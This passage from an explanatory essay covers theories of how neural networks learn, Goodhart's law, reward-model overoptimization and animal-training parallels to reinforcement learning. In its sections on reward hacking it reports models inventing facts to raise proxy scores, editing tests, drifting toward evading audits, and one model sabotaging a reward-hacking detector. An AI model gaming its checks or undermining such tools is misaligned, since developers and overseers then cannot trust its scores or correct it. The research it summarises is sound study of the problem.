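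This correction can make large models cheaper to tune. Suppose a unit receives an input of 1 from each of 1,000 units. If one training step raises every weight by 0.001, the unit's total rises by 1. With 10,000 inputs, the same step raises the total by 10, which could ruin training. A wider network therefore needs smaller steps, and the theory gives rules for changing the step size and the starting weights in each layer. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues used such rules to tune settings on a model with 40 million weights and transfer them to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning cost 7 per cent as much as pretraining it. According to Simon and colleagues, the theory still doesn't fully explain why the method works at ordinary widths.

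Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, tested universality throughout training. They trained models of about 10 to 80 million weights on chess games and small images, subtracted the estimated floor from each loss curve, and rescaled the curve to end at 1. The curves for different model sizes then coincided. When the step size shrank towards the end of training, the curves differed less than repeated runs of the same model normally do.

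The formula with a floor explains the basic effect. If each model gets the best amount of data for its size, the two terms above the floor end training in the same ratio, whatever the model's size. With a ratio of 1 and an exponent of 0.35, the excess loss halfway through training is (2^0.35 + 1)/2, or about 1.14, times its final value for a model of any size. The match broke down when Qiu and colleagues increased the data for larger models slightly too fast, or used the same step size at every width. The match is therefore a sensitive check on training settings. It is also an unusually good test of a borrowed intuition, because the experimenters knew what failure would look like.

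Researchers have applied renormalization to networks directly, but with less success so far. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025), Gorka Peraza Coppola, Moritz Helias and Zohar Ringel studied slightly nonlinear networks trained on data with power-law statistics. They could identify which changes to the network stop mattering as the amount of data grows, but had to alter the standard procedure, partly because data have no equivalent of the uniform space that physicists usually assume. The 2026 paper by Simon and colleagues uses renormalization mainly as an analogy for universality, and suggests convergent evolution as another.

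There is also evidence that networks with different designs, or trained on pictures and on text, develop increasingly similar representations as they improve. But how similar the representations appear depends heavily on how researchers measure them, so this is a weaker case of universality than the loss curves.

### Learning in jumps

Seung and colleagues found that some networks change as abruptly as water freezes when they are given more training examples. Suppose a single unit with 1,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, has to learn the answers of another unit of the same kind. About 10^179 settings have 146 wrong signs, and each gives the wrong answer to about a quarter of random questions. The chance that any given one answers 1,000 training examples correctly is 0.75^1,000, or about 10^−125, so about 10^54 of them would be expected to fit every example. After 1,500 examples, the expected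 number is about 10^−8.

The examples also rule out settings with fewer wrong signs. Even a single wrong sign makes about 2 per cent of answers wrong, and 1,500 examples will almost certainly expose it. The network therefore jumps from poor answers to perfect ones without a long stage of being nearly right. More exact methods put the jump at about 1.245 examples per weight. With continuous weights, a setting can be wrong by an arbitrarily small amount, so improvement is gradual. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, later used such ideas to build a rigorous theory of learning curves that allows both jumps and power laws.

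Language models have continuous weights, so this jump may not carry over to them. But researchers have found sudden changes during training. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on a kind of division in which numbers wrap around at 97, like hours on a clock. One network answered its training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it barely improved on held-out questions until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to master them. They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

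Neel Nanda and colleagues later analysed a network that had learned addition modulo 113. It represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations. This mechanism grew steadily while the network's score on held-out examples was still poor, and the score jumped only when the network had discarded its memorised answers. The sudden jump therefore followed a mostly gradual change inside the network.

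A similar change occurs in language models. An induction head is a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Blick Holdings", an induction head makes "Holdings" more likely the next time "Blick" appears. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that these heads formed in a short period early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. During that period, the loss on the 500th token of a text went from less than 0.15 below the loss on the 50th to about 0.4 below it. Induction heads normally need at least two layers, and models with one layer didn't show the change. When the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models changed abruptly too, which is better evidence that the heads cause the change than the timing alone.

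The newest theory deals with deeper networks than physicists could solve in the 1990s. In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025, published in *Physical Review X* in 2026), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues combined the physics of disordered materials with the mathematics of large tables of random numbers to predict how well a network with several layers can perform when it has about as many weights as training examples. In this theory, units specialise at transitions as the data increase, first in the earlier layers and then in the deeper ones. One of the researchers told Foffano, in *How AI Learns*, that the theory describes the best possible performance on a very specific task, and that whether practical training methods can reach it is a question for later work.

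*Phase transitions in neural networks pruning* (Pesce, He and Caldarelli, 2026) reports that removing a network's weights also causes a sudden transition, from working to failing, so the gradual decline that the connectionists expected continues only up to a point.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On arithmetic and other tasks, models scored near zero or chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved steeply. This pattern reminded people who knew some physics of phase transitions. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that a smooth decline in loss might hide such changes, quoting the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different".

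Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that some of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If mistakes are independent, steady progress on each token looks like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Average tokens right out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
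|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two measures. One required an exact match, and the other required the model to give the correct option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the scores rose gradually with model size instead of jumping. They also created apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict score.

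Wei replied that people who ask for a sum have little use for an answer with only most of its digits correct. That is a fair point about usefulness, but the underlying change could still be smooth. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues answered the objection more directly in 2024 by plotting scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when they used continuous scores. The objection also doesn't apply to induction heads, since Olsson and colleagues measured the change in the loss itself.

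A true phase transition gets sharper as the system gets larger, so a steep curve alone wouldn't convince a physicist. The jump in the unit with +1 and −1 weights does sharpen with size. Few studies of emergent abilities have checked for this, so "phase transition" is still mostly a metaphor there. Sudden and smooth learning can also coexist. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and that the frequencies of these skills follow a power law. The total loss would then fall smoothly because it combines many small drops that happen at different times.

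### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. It would predict averages over a whole network during training, as mechanics predicts motion, while other methods would explain what particular features mean. Their evidence includes solvable models, infinite limits, rules for transferring settings, universal behaviour and simple empirical laws.

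One of these laws concerns the largest curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes in the steepest direction. In the toy network with a single weight, the curvature is 8, and each step multiplies the distance from the correct weight by 1 − 8 × step size. With a step size of 0.05, the factor is 0.6, so the weight approaches its correct value, 3. With a step size above 0.25, which is 2/8, each step overshoots 3 by more than the last. When real networks are trained using the full training set at every step, the curvature typically rises to about this same limit, 2 divided by the step size, and stays near there while the loss keeps falling. Theorists can now explain why it stops rising, but not fully why it rises in realistic networks.

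The paper responds to the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory by arguing that large networks are recent and easy to experiment on, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. It accepts that explaining a whole language model will take a long time, but points to scaling laws and the transfer of settings as partial theories that are already useful. Its reply to the suggestion that AI will work out the theory first is less convincing. It says human experts are more likely to remain involved, which is a forecast about AI and has little to do with whether a theory exists. It also argues that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

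Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data rather than a theory of networks. The paper calls for both. The work on exponents partly supports this objection, since Cagnetta and colleagues predicted their curves from measurements of text alone, and Hestness and colleagues found that better networks left the slope unchanged. Physicists could ignore nearly everything about the individual molecules in a gas, but the exponents seem to depend on the structure of language, including its rare words and long-range correlations.

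## What happens when a model is trained to raise a score?

After pretraining, the score a model is trained to raise often comes from a reward model, and it is only a proxy for what the developers want. Economists and social scientists have warned since the 1970s about using proxies as targets.

### Money and test scores

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the measures used as targets seemed to have failed worst. He told a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a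 humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation. The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

One relationship in the British data failed badly. According to Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, the Bank fitted an equation for M3, a broad measure of money, to data from late 1963 to the autumn of 1971. In nine of the next ten quarters, M3 grew faster than the equation predicted, and in eight of those nine the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for M1, a narrower measure, had only two errors that large.

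But Hacche doesn't blame targets. In 1971 the Bank had lifted its ceilings on lending and encouraged banks to compete, so they began bidding for large deposits, which gave companies a new reason to hold such deposits. *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of Goodhart's original paper, covers the troubled years after the same reform. The law's original example is therefore less clear than its fame suggests, because the reform changed the economy that the equation described, and the equation could fail without anybody manipulating the figures.

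Manipulation is central to Campbell's law. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught pupils the answers to particular questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching, but not once the score had become the goal.

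Goodhart's remark suggests that when a language model is trained to raise a reward model's score, the score will stop tracking the quality of the answers. Campbell's law implies that the answers may also get worse.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that people had been calling Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines each briefly, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The table extends that example to all four. Its last column draws on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which discusses what happens when a reward model favours long answers.

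| Mechanism | Choosing players by height | Training on a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional: the proxy measures the goal imperfectly | The tallest candidates are not the best players | The top answer owes part of its score to luck |
| Extremal: the relationship changes at extreme values | Somebody nearly nine feet tall may struggle to run | Longer answers are better up to a point, but the model goes far beyond it |
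| Causal: proxy and goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other | Thick-soled shoes add height but no skill | Informative answers tend to be long, so the model adds words without information |
| Adversarial: somebody manipulates the proxy | Candidates lie about their height | The model works out how to deceive the grader |

Regressional failure is the mildest and the easiest to correct. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and random noise, and the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean will be, on average, only 1 point above the mean in quality, but higher scores still go with better answers. If quality falls while the score rises, something other than this noise must be responsible. Extremal failure can cause this, and it is harder to anticipate because everything looks normal until the optimisation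 becomes strong.

### A reward model in place of people

Finding out where quality starts to fall requires a very large number of reliable ratings, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, called proxies, learned to predict its choices. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion weights. The researchers then pushed up a proxy's score and recorded how the gold score changed.

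They pushed it up in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so no weights change. The other method was reinforcement learning, with the proxy's score as the reward. To measure how far either method moved the answers from those of the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

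KL = Σ p(x) × ln [p(x) / q(x)]

Here q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, p(x) is the probability after optimisation, and the sum runs over all possible answers. In Shannon's terms, the divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, or the extra surprise for somebody who still expects the original model. It is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed. If a model used to answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time and now does so 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

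For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as their measure of distance. With the original model's gold score set to 0, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the formulas to the data. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how soon it turns into a loss. The next table uses the first formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

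| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing from 147 answers gives the best result. Beyond that, choosing from more answers raises the proxy score but lowers the gold model's score, and with 24 million answers, the chosen one is no better than one picked at random. This is overoptimization, which means raising a proxy past the point where the real goal stops improving.

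The last row is an extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 60,000 answers. But they did include a real test of the best-of-n formula. The researchers chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. In that formula, gold reward returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, whatever the constants. In the formula for reinforcement learning it does so at about 2.7 times the distance, so the decline is more gradual. (This formula can't be right very close to the start, where it has an infinite slope.)

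### What made overoptimization better or worse

Larger proxies were harder to exploit, and β fell smoothly as their size increased. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

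Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score a model could reach at a given distance, but not the gold score. It had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is useful for tracking a single method but not for comparing the two.

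Gao and colleagues trace the shortfall in α mostly to regressional failure, and β mostly to extremal failure. As optimisation continues, the answers look less and less like those the proxy learned from, and its judgement gets worse. On this account, training a new reward model on recent answers should help. If the total distance is split equally over k rounds, each with a new reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term:

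extra gold reward = β × d × ln k

With β = 0.25, a distance of 4 and four rounds, this adds about 1.4. The calculation assumes the constants stay the same in every round and the distances can be added together. Wolf and colleagues found in 2025 that further rounds reduce overoptimization, but by less each time.

Gao and colleagues measured the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between human ratings and what people really want. The gold model is itself a network trained to predict human ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. The experiment also showed no adversarial failure. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 weren't capable enough for it, and they warned that their formulas might not hold for models that were.

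### When is it safe to raise a proxy?

Some proxies are safe no matter how hard a system optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. They give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no change that raises its score leaves fewer rooms clean. But if the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy can be hacked, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

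The safe version stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans only the attic, on 60 per cent of days. It averages 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleaned the attic on 50 per cent of days and the kitchen every day, it would average 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy even though it earns less true reward.

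Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. If every such policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. They also proved that a useful unhackable proxy generally exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line when described by how often they take each action in each situation.

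The discouraging theorem is the one that applies to language models, because they choose their words partly at random and training can adjust the probabilities by tiny amounts. But it shows only that a harmful change exists, and training may never make it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, and suggest studying proxies that are safe with high probability or under limited optimisation.

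### Rare but enormous errors

The harm a proxy does also depends on how often it makes very large errors. Errors can be light-tailed, like adult height, where nobody is ten times the average, or heavy-tailed, like wealth, where a few people have thousands of times the average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law, in which the proxy overstates the improvement. Errors that follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's produce a strong form, in which a higher score goes with a worse outcome among the highest-scoring options.

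Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can protect against such errors. With the penalty, training maximises this quantity:

average reward − λ × KL

λ sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Now suppose the model can get a reward of at least 1,000 for a worthless answer that exploits an error in the reward model. If it gives such answers once in 1,000 times, they add at least 1 to its average reward. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare those answers were to begin with. In the table, the chance of an error larger than x in the original model is 1/x² in the heavy-tailed case and follows a standard normal distribution in the light-tailed case. Every row raises the average reward by at least 1.

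| Smallest error exploited | How often the new model exploits it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.14 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 500 |

If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, exploiting larger errors takes less divergence for the same gain in average reward, so a model can get a very high average reward with almost no divergence. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, and it is no more useful than the original. The divergence needed rises steeply when the errors are light-tailed, so the penalty on divergence discourages this strategy. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough can make quality arbitrarily high.

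The reassuring result assumes that errors are independent of quality, which the researchers doubt is true in practice. Gao and colleagues' gold scores support this doubt, because they fell, and independent, normally distributed noise could not have caused that. The alarming result shows that bad policies with high reward and low divergence exist, but not that training would find them.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two openly available reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that would get an unusually high score. A model that produced the best such text 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 from the original model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They worry about future rewards, since heavy tails are common in the real world. A reward with an upper limit can't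 have this problem, but it can have others.

### A lawyer that stops answering

Training can raise a model's score without improving its performance on the intended task. In the workshop paper *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their hand-made reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. During training, the average of this proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward, which was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed close to zero.

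On 320 new questions, accuracy fell from 50 per cent, which is chance level, to 7.2 per cent. It fell because the model mostly stopped giving readable answers, not because it learned to choose wrong ones. The share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent. This also explains why the true reward looked flat. Right and wrong answers nearly cancelled each other out at the start, and missing answers counted as zero at the end, so the average reward hardly changed despite the fall in accuracy.

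The cause may simply be that many answer lines were cut off. The instructions put the answer on the last line, but the reward favored longer responses, and by the end of training responses reached the 256-token limit. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet distinguish this from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. They ran the training only once, and few developers would use such a crude reward. A measure they had designed to detect the problem also failed, because it depended almost entirely on length and so reached its ceiling along with the proxy.

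### Who pays for invented facts?

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more realistic experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, using learned reward models and a KL penalty. They borrowed a second idea from economics, rent-seeking, which means getting income without creating anything of value, as when a firm persuades its regulator to keep competitors out. In their experiment, the language model is the firm, the proxy is the regulator, and "rent" is the part of the proxy score that two larger gold models don't support.

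By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in proxy score was rent, but the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the KL penalty, and the gold score did fall more in one exploratory run with a weaker penalty. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works like early stopping, since training that stops early enough never reaches the steep decline.

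The way models raised their scores depended on the proxy. The researchers asked the models about laws, novels, towns and other things that do not exist. One proxy, built on a Qwen model, gave higher scores for confident details, and models trained on it invented them in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, up from 83 to 95 per cent before training. Another, built on a Llama model, gave higher scores for cautious replies about how to look things up. Models trained on that proxy invented far less, but they left 67 to 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

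Neither proxy detected when a model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. But agreeing earned no extra reward, and its frequency changed little during training. Training may therefore leave undetected errors about as common as before, while it amplifies errors that the proxy rewards.

Campbell had wanted to build outside checks like the one in Texarkana into social programmes, and Wang and colleagues tried something similar. For some answers, they replaced the proxy score with the gold score minus a fine for excessive rent. When they kept the expected fine the same, frequent checks with small fines worked better than rare checks with large fines, which were hardly better than no checks at all. They also tried checking only suspicious answers, which the main proxy scored much higher than a second proxy did. Slightly more answers than expected then fell just below the threshold for a check,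 which the researchers describe as a first sign of evasion. Some taxpayers similarly report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins.

Automatic checks are also proxies. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematical problem can't distinguish a valid proof from a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Coding agents can edit files and run programs, so they have more ways to exploit a check, such as rewriting the tests that are supposed to judge their work. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the system's designers did not want. The term is older than language models and also covers a boat-racing program that circled for bonus points instead of finishing the course.

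### A warning without a forecast

In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold score fell, in Wang and colleagues' it levelled off, and the legal model stopped answering almost entirely. All three results fit Goodhart's law. Goodhart warned in 1975 that a proxy becomes less reliable once somebody puts pressure on it, and this held in a setting he had no reason to think about then. But he didn't predict when the real goal would stop improving or how badly things would then go. He wrote only that a regularity "will tend to collapse", which is hard to refute.

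Gao and colleagues can predict where a peak will be only after taking measurements from a particular setup and fitting α and β to them. Nobody could have derived those values from Goodhart's observation about British monetary policy. Goodhart's law is also a poor guide to whether a proxy is worth using. In the worked example, choosing the best of ten answers captures 83 per cent of the greatest possible improvement and does no harm. Many developers have trained useful chatbots with imperfect reward models by stopping the training in time.

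### Cheating that spreads

The social scientists did not foresee that learning to cheat on one measure could change behaviour in other situations. Campbell's law gives us reason to expect that the contractors in Texarkana would teach to the test, but no reason to expect that they would become dishonest about everything else.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a change in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program stop early and report success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models and that could be cheated in these ways. Because the model was told about the tricks, the experiment can't show how often a model would discover them unaided.

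Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to earning a reward. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own study, in 12 per cent of cases it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. Further training on human ratings made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent.

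One of the most effective remedies was to change the instructions. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They think the two are linked through pretraining. In ordinary text, people who cheat often do other bad things too, so training that strengthens cheating may also strengthen other bad behaviour. Permission seems to weaken this link because the model is no longer breaking the rules when it does what they allow.

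## Do animal trainers' lessons apply to reinforcement learning?

Three lessons that animal trainers learned from using rewards seem to have counterparts in machine learning: complex behaviour has to be built up in steps, badly timed rewards produce pointless rituals, and trained animals slip back into instinct. But the inventors of reinforcement learning took some of their ideas from theories of animal learning, so part of the agreement is inherited and doesn't confirm the lessons.

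In the 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike timed cats as they escaped from puzzle boxes. He concluded that actions with satisfying results become more likely, which he later called the law of effect. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a formula for how an animal comes to expect food after a signal:

change in expectation = learning rate × (food received − food expected)

With a learning rate of 0.3 and one unit of food each time, the expectation rises from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then about 0.66. It rises more slowly as the food becomes less surprising. The formula also explains why an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone the experimenter adds later. The food no longer surprises the animal, so there is no error to learn from.

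Richard Sutton had studied psychology before he and Andrew Barto began working on AI together in the late 1970s. He told Crair (2025), in *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, that he had been "mining the psychological literature for animals". A formula that Sutton and Barto developed lets a program learn at every step, even when the reward comes much later:

error = reward + γ × (value expected from the next situation) − (value expected from this one)

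Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Sutton says reinforcement learning is "basically instrumental learning", psychologists' term for learning from the consequences of one's actions.

In Hesse's terms, the fact that rewarded answers become more frequent belongs to the positive analogy, because engineers wrote it into the algorithm. They did not build in the broader claim that a single gradual, error-driven way of learning works in many domains. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that deep learning supports this old belief, but he adds that deep learning's successes also depend on network designs that go far beyond anything the early theorists imagined.

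A lesson from animal training therefore deserves credit only for what it adds to the law of effect. At best, it describes a process that causes the same effect in animals and networks. It may also lead researchers to a good experiment even if the causes differ, or it may describe only a loose similarity between outcomes.

### Why learners need shaping

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals by shaping, or rewarding successive steps towards a complex behaviour. To teach a pigeon to turn in a circle, a trainer might reward any slight turn to the left, then only a quarter turn, then only a half turn. A trainer who waited for a full circle might never give a reward. Crair reports that Skinner taught pigeons to play simple tunes on four-key pianos this way.

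Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, worked out the mathematics for a simple network. It makes a series of T choices, each with two options, and learns only if every choice in the series is right. A network that guesses gets a reward once in 16 attempts if T is 4, and once in 4,096 if T is 12. The time needed to learn a single skill grows roughly like this:

learning time ∝ 2^(T − 2) / (T − 2)

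Going from 4 choices to 12 makes learning take about 51 times as long. Most of that time passes early on, when the network has hardly any successes to learn from.

Lee and colleagues then gave the network a task that combined several skills. One version of the network practised each skill separately before attempting the combination, and the other attempted the combination from the start. Separate practice could be much faster, especially when T was large or when the network began by giving the wrong skills too much weight. With moderate noise in how the network learned to combine the skills, only the version that had practised them separately succeeded.

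The model is very simple. Its skills are unrelated, and the combined task is a weighted sum of them, while many real tasks are sequences of steps. Practising parts separately is also only one kind of shaping. But any learner that learns only from success faces the same difficulty. Lee and colleagues cite a survey that found ordering examples from easy to hard brings only marginal benefits when networks train on standard labelled data. That fits their explanation, because a labelled example provides the right answer even when the network's guess is wrong.

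A program can sometimes learn without a trainer's help. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward for the moves in between. It played against itself, so its opponent was never far above its level and it always had some wins to learn from. Pretraining gives language models a similar advantage, since a model that already solves one problem in ten has some successes to learn from.

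Animals and networks both need shaping because neither can learn from a reward it never receives.

### Riding in circles

Intermediate rewards can also teach the wrong thing. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. Using shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology, they at first rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer.

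Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. When the program moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives this in addition to its normal reward:

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If γ is 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. For a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the total is:

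[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a loop of any length earns nothing extra. For the cyclist, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres:

| Part of the circle | Distance to goal afterwards | Reward for progress only | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | From 100 m to 80 m | +20 | +20 |
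| Away from the goal | From 80 m to 100 m | 0 | −20 |
| Whole circle | 100 m, as at the start | +20 | 0 |

If γ is less than 1, the extra rewards from a single loop can add up to something other than zero. But over an endless run, their discounted total is −Φ(first situation). That total is the same however the program behaves, so the extra rewards don't change which behavior is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. Wiewiora's later note, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several common algorithms, safe shaping rewards have the same effect as changing the program's initial estimates of how valuable its actions are. Safe shaping therefore amounts to giving the learner better first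 guesses, which an animal trainer cannot do directly.

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared methods on a humanoid robot and found that potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally. Their practical advantage was that the results depended much less on how large the designers made the extra rewards.

The theorem also can't repair a bad original reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat-racing program that circled for bonus points. In its game, CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the program scored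 20 per cent more than human players.

The targets were part of the game's own scoring system, and nobody had added them to help the program learn. Adding a potential would not have reduced the advantage of staying in the lagoon. The boat is an example of Goodhart's law, whereas the cyclist had a good final goal but a badly designed reward for learning to reach it.

In Skinner's method, the trainer stops rewarding quarter turns once a pigeon reliably makes half turns. The cyclist's reward stayed the same throughout, so an early step towards the goal kept earning a reward.

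### Superstitious pigeons

*'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (Skinner, 1948) describes an experiment in which hungry pigeons received food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise, another thrust its head into a corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner argued that each bird happened to be doing something when food appeared, so it did that more often, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next appeared. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this process as a positive feedback loop.

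The habits could be very persistent. One bird, by then fed once a minute, learned to hop from side to side. After Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly gave up.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the work with six pigeons and recorded what each bird did every second between meals. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped their wings or pecked at the floor, and these activities varied from bird to bird. Shortly before the next meal, nearly all of them ended up pecking at or near the wall where the food appeared. The pattern was much the same whether or not the food depended on pecking.

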